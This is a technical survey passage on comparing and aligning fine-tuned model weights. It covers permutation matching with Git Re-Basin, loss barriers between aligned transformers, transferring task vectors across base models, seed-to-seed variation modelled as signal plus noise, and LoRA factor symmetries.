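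A cosine near zero doesn't prove that two models are unrelated, because a reordered or rotated copy could give the same result. Zhang and Goldstein's method looks for such hidden relationships:

1. Take the embedding matrix of each model, which has one row per token, and keep the tokens that both vocabularies contain.
2. Find the rotation or reflection U that best maps one set of rows onto the other.
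3. Find the reordering P that is closest to U.
4. Estimate the probability of so close a match by chance as d!·exp(−t²/2), where d is the length of each row and t is the sum of the diagonal entries of PUᵀ.

A perfect match gives t = d. The factor d! accounts for the method's search through all d! orders for the best one. With d = 1,000, this factor is enormous, but the exponential outweighs it once t exceeds about 109. On LeaFBench, a benchmark for recognising related language models, the method classified every case correctly. It can still fail under some combinations of transformations.

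A match shows that two models share an ancestor but does not identify the exact base model. Two instruction-tuned models from the same base would match each other, as would two models pretrained from the same random starting weights. So before subtracting weights, a researcher should compare the full weights with every plausible checkpoint, including intermediate ones, and check the result against the developer's records.

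### Matching units with Git Re-Basin

For models without a common ancestor, an alignment method has to work out which units correspond. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa published an influential one, Git Re-Basin, in 2022. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, explain its weight matching procedure, which needs no data. It relies on the idea that two units probably correspond if their incoming and outgoing weights are similar. To align model A with model B, it works as follows:

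1. Start with all of A's units in their original order.
2. Choose one hidden layer and keep the order of every other layer fixed.
3. Give each pair of one unit from A and one from B a score, the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
4. Pair the units one to one so that the total score is as high as possible, and reorder A's units accordingly.
5. Do the same for the next layer, and keep going through the network until the order stops changing.

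In symbols, step 4 chooses the reordering P_ℓ of layer ℓ that maximises

⟨W_ℓᴮ, P_ℓ W_ℓᴬ P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ, P_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ P_ℓᵀ⟩,

where ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices. This is a linear assignment problem, the same kind of problem as assigning workers to jobs. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly, in a time that grows with the cube of the number of units.

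As an example, take a layer with two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

| Unit | Incoming weights in A | Outgoing weight in A | Incoming weights in B | Outgoing weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 1 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 1 | (2, 2) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −2 | (0, 1) | −2 |

The score for A's unit 1 and B's unit 1 is 3·3 + 1·0 + 1·1 = 10. The full set of scores is:

| | B's unit 1 | B's unit 2 | B's unit 3 |
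|---|---|---|---|
| A's unit 1 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| A's unit 2 | 7 | 3 | −3 |
| A's unit 3 | −2 | 0 | 5 |

Keeping the original order gives a total score of 10 + 3 + 5 = 18. Always taking the highest remaining score gives the same pairing, because it takes the 10 first and leaves A's unit 2 with a match that scores only 3. The best assignment pairs A's unit 1 with B's unit 2 and A's unit 2 with B's unit 1, for a total of 9 + 7 + 5 = 21. This reduces the squared distance between the two sets of weights from 10 to 4.

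Each assignment is optimal for its own layer, but finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Reordering one layer never lowers the total score, but the procedure can stop at an order that is not the best overall. It also maximises similarity between weights, which does not necessarily minimise the loss of a mixture.

Attention heads also complicate alignment, because a program that treats the units of all heads as one layer may move a unit from one head to another, which changes what the network computes. Rinaldi and colleagues therefore match whole heads first, by comparing their singular values, which don't depend on the order of the units inside. They then match the units within each pair of heads.

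### Matching by activations and by training

Activation matching compares units by their activations instead of their weights. The method runs both models on the same text, records every unit's activation at every token, and computes the correlation between each unit of A and each unit of B. It then solves the same assignment problem with these correlations as scores. The choice of text can affect the result.

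Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, tested this on five of the MultiBERTs, which are copies of BERT pretrained from different random weights and with different data orders. They recorded activations on 100,000 sentences from books and measured barriers on Wikipedia text for all ten pairs. With the feed-forward layers already aligned, averaging the attention layers without aligning them gave a barrier of 4.31. Matching the units within heads but keeping the heads in order reduced it to 4.13, and matching the heads as well reduced it to 3.71. Even after alignment, the average correlation between matched units was no higher than 0.3.

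Surprisingly, when they aligned only the weights connected to the residual stream, every order they computed from activations raised the barrier, from 4.95 with the original order to between 7.34 and 9.38. One reason may be that the same order has to work for every layer, from the embeddings to the output. Another is that the two models' streams may differ by a rotation, which no reordering can undo.

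Learned matching trains the alignment directly to lower the loss. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus and colleagues start from a weight matching solution. At each training step, they mix the two models in roughly equal parts, measure the mixture's loss on some training examples, and adjust the reorderings and the rotation of the residual stream to lower it. Every adjustment is a symmetry, so each original model still computes exactly the same function.

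In their experiments, training barely changed the reorderings found by weight matching. Nearly all the improvement came from adjusting the rotation, mostly by less than 45 degrees. This fits the second explanation for Verma and Elbayad's result, although the two groups used different models.

### How far alignment removes the barrier

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that solutions found by ordinary training have no barrier on the straight line between them once their hidden units are put in a suitable order. Their evidence came from wide, simple networks that read handwritten digits, and Ainsworth and colleagues found zero barriers for widened ResNets, a family of image classifiers. The conjecture is only that a suitable order exists, so if an alignment method leaves a barrier, the conjecture may be false or the method may have missed the right order.

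Transformers seem to need more than reordering. The first two columns of this table show barriers for models that Theus and colleagues trained from scratch. The other two columns come from Li and Shen, who used the released Pythia language models with 160 million and 1 billion weights.

| Alignment | Small vision transformer | Small GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
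| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 | – | – |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching of one model | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Learned matching of both models | – | – | 0.18 | 0.23 |

When Theus and colleagues allowed only reorderings in the learned matching, the barriers were 0.45 for the vision transformer and 1.58 for GPT-2, so the rotation was essential. Weight matching, which worked fairly well on the small models, hardly helped the Pythia models and slightly raised the barrier for the one with 1 billion weights.

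Li and Shen transform both models instead of one, which makes good alignments easier for training to find. This adds no new alignments, because any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single transformation of one model. The method also works on larger models. For the two Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights, the barrier fell from 3.74 to 0.18. For a pair of 1.8-billion-weight models trained on different text collections, it fell from 7.50 to 0.55. Two versions of OLMo-7B still had a barrier of 1.53, down from 8.10. A loss rise of that size cuts the typical probability of the correct next token to about a fifth. Li and Shen suggest that differences in data, starting weights or training may explain the remaining barrier, but they did not test these explanations.

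The low barriers need careful interpretation because Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the loss on held-out text from the same collection. At 6.9 billion weights, the two original models had perplexities of about 13, where perplexity is the exponential of the loss and lower is better. After alignment, a mixture with nine parts of one model and one part of the other had a perplexity of 9.7, and the equal mixture had 15.7. Before alignment, the nine-to-one mixture had 16.2. Training the alignment therefore seems to have fitted the mixtures to Wikipedia text as well as matching the models. The loss rises towards the middle of the path by 0.18 when measured from the original models and by 0.48 when measured from the nine-to-one mixture.

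Mixing the aligned models also reduces accuracy more than the barrier suggests. On SciQ, a science test, the original 1-billion-weight model scored 83.9 percent and the aligned mixture scored 64.4 percent. On PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two ways to do an everyday task, accuracy fell from 71.0 to 56.4 percent, not far above guessing. Mixing the models without alignment gave lower scores on both tests, 35.5 percent on SciQ and 54.4 percent on PIQA.

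Tran and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result with weight matching that also aligns the matrices inside each head. They gave part of a trained network new random weights, retrained that part with several seeds, and measured the barriers between the resulting models. The models were connected in every setting when only the first attention layer was replaced. When the whole network was replaced, they were connected on small datasets but not on ImageNet or three large text collections, even after a broad search over head orders and seeds. The method didn't use the trained rotation that mattered so much in Theus and colleagues' results, so the remaining barriers may be due to the method as much as to the models. Tran and colleagues point out that no known test can show that an alignment is the best possible.

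Another drawback of learned matching for interpreting weight differences is that it picks the alignment that makes mixtures of the models work well on certain data, which may not pair units with the same role. The difference between two aligned models also reflects both of their entire training histories, rather than a small update to a shared starting point.

### Carrying a task vector to another base model

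Ilharco and colleagues combined only models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint. When a developer releases a new base model with the same architecture, a user might want to apply an old task vector to it instead of repeating the fine-tuning. Rinaldi and colleagues align the old base with the new one, apply the resulting reordering π to the task vector τ, and add π(τ) to the new base. One alignment is enough for any number of task vectors from the old base.

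They tested this on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, pretrained on different image collections. The table shows the new base's accuracy and the change in percentage points from adding the task vector.

| Task | New base | Unaligned vector | Git Re-Basin | Rinaldi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 49.0 | −7.6 | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.0 | −22.0 | +0.8 | +3.6 |
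| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.4 | −5.4 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.5 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.2 |

Alignment prevents damage. The unaligned satellite vector also cut accuracy on a set of unrelated images by 16 points, while the aligned one left it almost unchanged. But fine-tuning had raised the old base's accuracy on satellite images above 95 percent, and the aligned vector recovers only about a tenth of the possible gain.

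Even a perfect reordering would probably not fully preserve the effect of ΔW, because training on other data gives the new base different activations.

Newer methods use data from the target model. *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) describes three from 2026. GradFix, for models with the same architecture, uses the signs of the target's gradients on a few labelled examples to decide which entries of the task vector to keep. Theseus and BiCo can also move task vectors between models of different widths and depths. They estimate rotations between the two models' internal spaces, Theseus from activations and BiCo partly from gradients.

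The paper's own method, ARIADNE, transfers changes in activations instead of moving the weights. It records how fine-tuning changed the activations after each block of the source model, rotates those changes into the target's coordinates, and uses regression to find a weight update that reproduces them in the target. Rotating the source model's residual stream doesn't change the result, because the estimated rotation compensates for it.

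The comparison covered eight image tasks and transferred fine-tuning from a smaller vision transformer to a larger one, using ten batches of calibration images. The larger model's average accuracy was 73.9 percent before the transfer. It rose to 75.6 percent with Theseus, 77.1 percent with BiCo and 84.5 percent with ARIADNE. Fine-tuning the larger model directly gave 94.6 percent, so ARIADNE recovered about half of the possible gain. When fine-tuning was transferred from the larger model to the smaller one, ARIADNE recovered slightly less than half, and Theseus recovered nothing. The gains varied widely between tasks. In the larger model, accuracy on traffic signs rose from 58.6 to 84.2 percent, but accuracy at identifying car models, already 93.0 percent, didn't change.

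### Comparing effects instead of weights

Park and Cho take the idea of comparing effects further in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (October 2026). They study models that turn images and text into vectors and measure how well an image fits a caption by the cosine between the two. For a fixed set of images x_i and captions p_j, they define a task descriptor with the entries

D_ij = cosine(x_i, p_j) after fine-tuning − cosine(x_i, p_j) before fine-tuning.

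Suppose fine-tuning raises the cosine similarity between an aerial photograph and "forest" from 0.20 to 0.30, and lowers its similarity with "river" from 0.22 to 0.15. That photograph's row in the descriptor is (0.10, −0.07). The descriptor has one row per image and one column per caption whatever the model's architecture, and no symmetry of the weights can change it. We can therefore compare, add and subtract descriptors from very different models without alignment.

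Park and Cho fine-tuned six models from different families on eight tasks. Descriptors of the same task from different models had an average cosine of 0.47, while descriptors of different tasks from the same model averaged 0.23. This separation holds only on average, because two satellite-image tasks in the same model had a cosine of 0.57, which is above the 0.47 average but reasonable for such similar tasks. Descriptors of the same task also differ considerably between models. If each descriptor were the sum of a part common to all models and an unrelated part of its own, a cosine of 0.47 would mean that the two parts were about equally large.

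The common part is still enough to transfer a task. Park and Cho edit the last layer of a target model so that its descriptor matches one measured on another model. When they combined two tasks from two other models, accuracy rose by 18.1 points on one task and 11.6 on the other, which is 80 and 74 percent of the gains from the target's own descriptors. Random descriptors of the same size lowered accuracy on the tasks from 61 to about 32 percent, so the gains depended on the content of the descriptors. The method didn't help on the two tasks with the most categories, where the target's own descriptors raised accuracy by only about 2 points.

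Park and Cho's seed test covered three models and two tasks. Descriptors agreed at 0.93 to 0.97, but weight differences agreed at only 0.14 to 0.24. The three seeds set the starting values of rank-4 LoRA adapters and the order of the training batches. Mismatched units don't explain the low agreement between the weights, because the runs in each comparison started from the same base model and Park and Cho multiplied out the LoRA factors before comparing. The runs produced different weight changes with nearly the same effect on these images and captions.

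A descriptor records only changes that affect the chosen images and captions. EuroSAT has ten categories and therefore ten captions, so its descriptor can reflect at most ten directions in a space with hundreds. Two models can match in all ten and still have changed differently in the rest. The method also needs a model that compares two kinds of input, such as images and text, so it doesn't apply directly to ordinary language models. Finally, a descriptor doesn't show where in the network the change took place.

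## How much of a weight difference changes with the seed

Fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model, and so share its coordinates, can still produce very different weight differences because of randomness during training. What a researcher can learn from a weight difference depends on how much of it would reappear if the training were repeated with a different seed.

### Sources of randomness

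Six things can differ between two runs of the same fine-tuning recipe:

| Source | What differs between the runs | When it plays no part |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The order in which a processor adds numbers, and so the rounding | The program forces a fixed order |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when the model sees them | All runs use the same shuffle |
| Dropout and data augmentation | Which units dropout switches off, and the random crops of each image | The recipe uses neither |
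| New parameters | The starting values of a new output layer or of LoRA's matrix A | Full fine-tuning adds no parameters |
| Data sample | Which examples the training set contains | All runs use the same set |
| Pretraining run | The base model itself | All runs start from one checkpoint |

A seed usually controls several of these sources, but it doesn't control the hardware, and in most fine-tuning code it doesn't change the data sample or the base model. In full fine-tuning of a language model without dropout, a new seed may change only the data order. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned image classifiers whose output layer they had computed from a text encoder, so their seeds changed only the order and random alterations of the images. Studies also vary so few sources because some are harder to change. A new shuffle requires only a new seed, whereas a new data sample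 requires more data and a new base model requires another pretraining run.

If every run trains on the same 1,000 examples, the quirks of those examples affect every run. Their effects then look repeatable, even though a fresh sample from the same source would have different quirks.

In long training from random weights, which source of randomness varies may matter less. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, pretrained several copies of a small language model and averaged their outputs, which helps only if the copies make different errors. Changing only the data order or only the starting weights gave most of the benefit of changing both.

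### How small differences grow

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. Two runs with the same program, data and seed can therefore compute slightly different gradients.

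Training can then enlarge the gap. Suppose two copies of a weight differ by a tiny amount d, and the loss has curvature h. One gradient step of size η changes the gap to (1 − ηh)d, so the gap shrinks where the loss curves gently upwards and grows where it curves downwards. If it grows by 1 percent per step, a gap of one millionth reaches 1 after about 1,400 steps. AdamW can separate the copies faster. Its first step moves every weight by nearly the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient, so a rounding error that flips the sign of a near-zero gradient sends the two copies in opposite directions.

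Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this growth in pretraining. They started three runs of a billion-weight language model from identical initial weights, with the same seed, code and settings. After one step, nearly all the weight matrices differed between runs, and the distance between two runs was 2.5 millionths of the size of the weights. By step 100, the distance was about 2 percent, more than 7,000 times as large.

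They also repeated one released pretraining run for all 69,369 steps. The repeat finished 1.34 away from the original, relative to the size of the weights. Released runs with different seeds were 1.42 apart, about the distance between perpendicular vectors of equal length. The cosine between the final weights was 0.110 for the repeat and its original, compared with 0.0004 for different seeds. The repeat used different hardware and software from the original, but that explains little of the gap, because a second repeat on the same kind of machine as the first ended 1.32 away from it. That distance corresponds to a cosine of about 0.13 if the two sets of weights are equally large.

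These cosines compare entire sets of weights, not weight differences. The two models in a same-seed pair started from identical random weights, and what remains of those weights could account for the 0.110. Models with different starting weights also store their units in different positions, so the 0.0004 doesn't mean they learned unrelated things.

Chang and colleagues relate their result to earlier work on image classifiers. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing one bit of one starting weight, in otherwise deterministic training, varied final performance about as much as any other source of randomness. Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) call this sensitivity a butterfly effect. Because of it, the effects of the sources don't simply add, and removing one source may hardly reduce the variation between runs if another remains to start the divergence.

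Fine-tuning is shorter and starts from a trained network, and small disturbances don't always grow to full size during it. In Nikolich and colleagues' experiment, removing the incorrect solutions from the training data hardly changed the update's direction, while a new seed changed it greatly. If every disturbance grew to full size, removing examples would have separated the runs as much as a new seed did. A fine-tuning study that varies only one source of variation may therefore miss much of the variation from the others.

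### A repeatable part plus noise

A simple model makes between-seed cosines easier to interpret. Let δᵢ be the weight difference from run i, written as one long vector, and split it into two parts:

δᵢ = μ + εᵢ.

Here μ is the repeatable component, the same in every run, and εᵢ is the noise of run i. The model assumes that the noise averages to zero over seeds, is independent between runs and has the same length σ in each. With millions of weights, independent noise vectors are normally almost perpendicular to one another and to μ, so their dot products nearly vanish. For two different runs, this leaves

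δᵢ·δⱼ = ‖μ‖² and ‖δᵢ‖² = ‖μ‖² + σ².

Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives the between-seed cosine:

ρ = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + σ²).

The between-seed cosine, ρ, is therefore the share of an update's squared length that comes from the repeatable component, μ. The cosine between one update and μ is √ρ, which is higher because μ has no noise.

Averaging brings the update closer to μ. The noise vectors of N runs are perpendicular, so their sum has squared length Nσ², and dividing the sum by N reduces this to σ²/N. The cosine between the average and μ is then

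‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + σ²/N) = √(Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

For ρ = 0.08, close to the lowest between-seed cosine that Nikolich and colleagues measured, this gives:

| Runs averaged | Length of the average (one run = 1) | Share of squared length in μ | Cosine with μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 8% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 47% | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 81% | 0.90 |

The share in the third column is also the expected cosine between two separate averages of that many runs. If two teams each averaged ten runs, the cosine between their averages would be only 0.47. Averaging cancels noise, which makes the vector shorter, so adding the average to the base model changes the weights much less than adding a single update.

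### When the model fails

The formulas can mislead if the runs fall into groups, as Juneja and colleagues' BERT models did. Suppose half the runs centre on μ + ν and half on μ − ν, where ν is perpendicular to μ. Suppose also that μ and ν each account for 10 percent of an update's squared length, and noise accounts for the other 80 percent. The cosine is then 0.2 between two runs from the same group and 0 between two from different groups. The mean over all pairs is about 0.1, the same as for a single group with ρ = 0.1. But the average of many runs approaches μ, halfway between the groups, where there may be a loss barrier. A list of the individual cosines would reveal the two groups.

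If one unstable run has noise ten times as long as the others', it dominates the average of ten runs. Runs can also share noise, for instance because they used the same data order or had the same noisy reference subtracted from them. The shared noise then counts as part of μ and raises the cosine.

### Fifty fine-tuned image models

Jang and colleagues tested this geometry by fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/32 model 50 times on ImageNet with different seeds. Within each layer, the weight differences from the 50 runs had nearly the same length, and the angle between every pair was nearly the same. They found the same pattern in sets of five or ten runs with other architectures, optimizers and datasets.

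They proved that if the lengths and angles are constant, every run lies at the same distance from the centre μ, and the deviations from μ are perpendicular to one another and to μ. They describe the runs as lying on a thin shell, with none close to its centre.

Averaging infinitely many runs is impossible, so they used the average of all 50 to approximate μ. The table shows how far single models and smaller averages were from that average, along with their accuracy on ImageNet and on five test sets of unusual images, such as sketches.

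| Runs averaged | Measured distance | Distance predicted by the model | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | – | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 9.19 | 9.19 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 7.44 | 7.43 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 5.63 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

The distance between an average of N runs and the true centre should be σ/√N. The table measures distance from the average of 50 runs instead, and each smaller average shares its runs with that one, so the predictions use σ√(1/N − 1/50). Fitting σ to the distance of single runs gives 13.27, and the other predictions use the same value. They match the measured distances extremely closely. The last row is zero by definition, because it compares the average of 50 with itself. That average should be about 1.9 from the true centre.

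Accuracy rose as the weights moved towards the centre. Averaging two runs removes about half of the squared noise, and it produced 60 percent of the ImageNet gain from averaging all 50. To check whether the noise contained anything useful, Jang and colleagues added random numbers to the 50-run average, matching their spread in each layer to that of the real runs. These artificial models were about as accurate as real ones. The seed-specific part of an update therefore seems to contribute no more here than random numbers of the same size would, whereas in the network b·a·x it is the whole solution.

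Model soups average the weights of models fine-tuned with different settings, such as learning rates. In another experiment, mixing two such models raised accuracy, but mixing no longer helped when researchers replaced each model with an average of 20 runs with its settings. Some of the benefit that people attribute to combining different settings may therefore come from cancelling noise.

Jang and colleagues turned the geometry into a way to get closer to the centre with only two runs. The average of two updates is too long, because it still contains noise. The point nearest to μ on the line from the base model to that average lies a fraction

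t = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

of the way along it. This is the square of the earlier formula for N = 2, with ρ measured separately for each layer. The correction reduced the distance from 9.19 to 7.62, a drop that fits a between-seed cosine of about 0.5. Accuracy on the unusual images rose from 47.8 to 50.4 percent, but ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. A version that also merged the models after every epoch reached 79.9 percent on ImageNet with two runs, while soups of 48 models reached 79.8 or 80.4 percent, depending on how the researchers chose the members.

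Noise explains only part of the gains on unusual images. The corrected average of two runs did better on these images than the average of all 50, although it was much further from the centre. Moving back towards the base model helps by itself, because CLIP loses some of its ability to handle other kinds of images when it is fine-tuned on ImageNet.

Within a network, output layers and biases (constants that a layer adds to its results) varied less between seeds than the attention and feed-forward matrices did. When Jang and colleagues examined single rows of a matrix instead of whole layers, the angles varied far more. A researcher therefore can't use the cosine for a whole layer to judge how repeatable the change to one unit is.

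### A cosine above chance can still be small

The cosine between two random vectors with n entries is typically about 1/√n in size. If we rotate the coordinates so that one vector points along the first axis, and scale the other to length 1, the cosine is the second vector's first entry. The squares of that vector's n entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so that average is 1/n.

For an update with 100 million entries, the chance level for the cosine is 0.0001. A between-seed cosine of 0.01 is 100 times that, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. But under the model above, the repeatable component accounts for only 1 percent of the update's squared length, and its cosine with a single run's update is only 0.1. The between-seed cosine would therefore be highly statistically significant even though 99 percent of the update's squared length is noise.

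The figure 1/√n also assumes that the updates are spread over all the weights. If two otherwise random updates have nearly all their magnitude in the same 1,000 weights, the chance level is about 0.03, however many weights the network has. Measuring the cosine between runs that should have nothing in common gives an estimate of the chance level without having to guess the effective number of weights.

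### A fully fine-tuned language model

Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, measured the weight differences of Laya, a text model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned all its weights four times on the same 2,818 examples with the same plain recipe, using a different seed each time. They also trained specialists with modified recipes. For example, one saw extra questions whose options had misleading names, so it had to rely on the options' descriptions.

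In the plain runs, updates from different seeds had a cosine of 0.42 with each other, so each update had an estimated cosine of 0.65 with the repeatable component. The signal-plus-noise model also fits the updates' sizes. Each update was 0.44 percent as large as the base weights. With a cosine of 0.42, the distance between two updates should be 0.47 percent of the size of the base weights, which is what Khan and colleagues measured.

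But the cosine between updates from different recipes was 0.41, almost as high as between updates from the same recipe. Nearly all of the repeatable component therefore comes from what these recipes share, such as the examples they have in common. A direction can appear with every seed and still be unrelated to the content a researcher wants to study.

Subtracting the same plain run from each specialist does not isolate the effect of the modified recipe, because the shared run makes the resulting differences similar. These differences had an average cosine of 0.45 between specialists, but subtracting that plain run from two other plain runs gave 0.50. Under the model, the two differences between plain runs are ε₁ − ε₀ and ε₂ − ε₀. Their dot product is σ² because both contain ε₀, and each has squared length 2σ², so their cosine is one half.

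Khan and colleagues then subtracted a different plain run for each seed, which removes the shared noise. The change due to the misleading names had a cosine of 0.04 between seeds. For another recipe, which stopped shuffling the answer options, the cosine was 0.02. As a control, pairs of changes from different recipes also gave 0.02. That is about 400 times the chance level for 421 million weights, so a cosine far above chance is little evidence that two changes share a recipe. Khan and colleagues estimate that the recipe accounts for about 3 percent of a specialist's change. Judged against the control, the share specific to the misleading names could be nearer 2 percent, and the no-shuffling recipe has no clear share of its own.

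### Weights vary more than behaviour

Laya's behaviour was more consistent than its weights. Two plain runs gave the same answer to about 90 percent of the test questions, although most of the squared length of each update was noise. Weight differences also agreed far less than their effects did in Ying and colleagues' brain-scan adapters and in Park and Cho's seed test.

Many changes to a network's weights leave its outputs on the data at hand unchanged. A small update δ changes the outputs by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives from the analysis of subliminal learning. Any part of δ that J maps to zero has no effect on those outputs, so training does not favor or correct it, and random steps can accumulate there. The cosine counts every weight equally, so it includes these random steps.

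The noise in Laya may not matter much for accuracy. Averaging the four plain runs changed accuracy by 0.3 points, which is within the uncertainty of a 743-question test. An improvement like the one in Jang and colleagues' experiment could be too small for this test to detect.

A weight change can work in another run even if most of it does not repeat across seeds. Khan and colleagues took the change that taught one specialist to ignore misleading names and added it to a plain run with another seed. On questions whose option names had been swapped, accuracy rose from 37.1 to 79.8 percent, close to the specialist's own 82.3 percent. They conclude that the skill lies in the few percent of the change that repeats. The transfer is consistent with that, but the vector they added also contained the seed-specific remainder, which could carry part of the skill. Testing the change averaged across seeds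 and the remainder separately would help decide between these explanations.

Agreement in behaviour also depends on the test, as Juneja and colleagues' two groups of BERT models showed.

### The pretraining run as a source of variation

Fine-tuning one checkpoint with many seeds doesn't measure variation between base models. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied that variation by pretraining 278 small transformers on the same data, with different starting weights and data orders. The data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only under code names, and the models had to infer each city's position from the statements.

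Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In the training questions, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two regions, and an answer counted as correct if within 10 degrees. The 278 models' final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent.

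To compare the two stages of training, they fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9 percent of the variance in the 98 scores, and the order of the fine-tuning data accounted for the rest. The pretraining share is probably lower in a typical set of models, because these seven came from across the whole range of results, while 216 of the 278 models were in the lowest group. With 43 models chosen at random and ten fine-tuning runs each, the share was 73.6 percent.

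The fine-tuning seed mattered most for models with middling scores. One of them scored between 9 and 31 percent depending on the order of the fine-tuning data, whereas the two weakest models never exceeded 10 percent. The pretraining seed set both the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data, and neither explained success alone. Yang and Park combined the starting weights of ten models with the pretraining data orders of all ten, and a model's original score did not predict how well its starting weights or its data order would do in other combinations.

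These were very small models of an artificial world, but the base model also seems to matter in ordinary language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their pretraining seed, and tested whether each could combine two facts it had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 30 to 54 percent. Each version had only one fine-tuning run in this comparison, so some of the spread may come from fine-tuning noise.

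The pretraining seed also affected the size of the weight differences. Among the 278 small models, those whose weights changed most during fine-tuning tended to do worse on the mixed questions, with a correlation of −0.40. Most of the models learned the training task well, so a large update didn't mean a model had learned more. Yang and Park suggest that models with a poor internal map of the cities had to rebuild it to fit the training questions. A repeatable component measured from one checkpoint may therefore partly reflect what that checkpoint lacked, and a model from another pretraining run on the same data could need a different change.

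## Low-rank adapters and their random starting point

The between-seed cosine was 0.42 for Laya, whose weights Khan and colleagues trained in full, but only 0.026 for Ying and colleagues' brain-scan adapters. Much of that gap probably comes from LoRA, because each run draws its matrix A at random, and the rows of A limit which input directions the update can respond to.

### Comparing products instead of factors

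LoRA's weight difference is ΔW = (α/r)BA, and for any invertible matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A give the same product. Suppose A and B are both the 2×2 identity matrix, and R has the rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). Then R⁻¹A has the rows (1, −10) and (0, 1). The product is unchanged, but the cosine similarity between A and R⁻¹A is only 0.14.

An adapter's rank components, each formed by one column of B and the matching row of A, are just as arbitrary. Some methods delete the components that seem unimportant. In the example, deleting the second component changes the product by a matrix of norm 1 with the original factors and norm 10 with the new ones. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable choice of factors can make this change arbitrarily large.

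Averaging adapters factor by factor also goes wrong. The average of two A matrices times the average of two B matrices is

(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)/4.

Each adapter's update has a weight of a quarter instead of a half, and the last two terms belong to neither adapter. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that such rules depend on the arbitrary choice of factors. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mostly Reading* that their merged adapters achieved 82 percent of the originals' score when they merged four, and 62 percent when they merged 32. They at first attributed this decline to merging itself, but it disappeared when they used the correct scale.

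The product BA has none of these problems, and comparing two products doesn't require writing them out. With c = α/r, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, compute their dot product as

⟨ΔW, ΔW′⟩ = cc′ · tr[(BᵀB′)(A′Aᵀ)],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. At rank 32, this needs only two 32 by 32 matrices. Anyone who needs the factors themselves, for example to train a network that reads adapters, can first put them in a standard form. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) does this with the singular value decomposition of the product, splitting each singular value evenly between B and A.

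### The input side and the output side

The factors are arbitrary, but *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that changing them by R leaves the spaces they span unchanged. The rows of A span the adapter's input subspace, which contains the directions it can respond to, and the columns of B span its output subspace, which contains the directions it can write to.

The subspace overlap from the first section, ‖UᵀU′‖²/k, applies to either side. Du, He and Feng (2026) call this measure Projector Dice in *What Should Federated LoRA Share?* and use a form that also works for subspaces of different dimensions. Pulici and colleagues report the square root of the overlap. For two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the overlap is about 0.002 and its square root is about 0.044, so published values need to be on the same scale before they are compared.

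### Why two seeds disagree

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix at the start of training. By the chain rule, the gradient is cGAᵀ for B and cBᵀG for A. B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero too, and the first step of size η changes only B:

B = −ηc·GAᵀ, and so ΔW = −ηc²·G·AᵀA.

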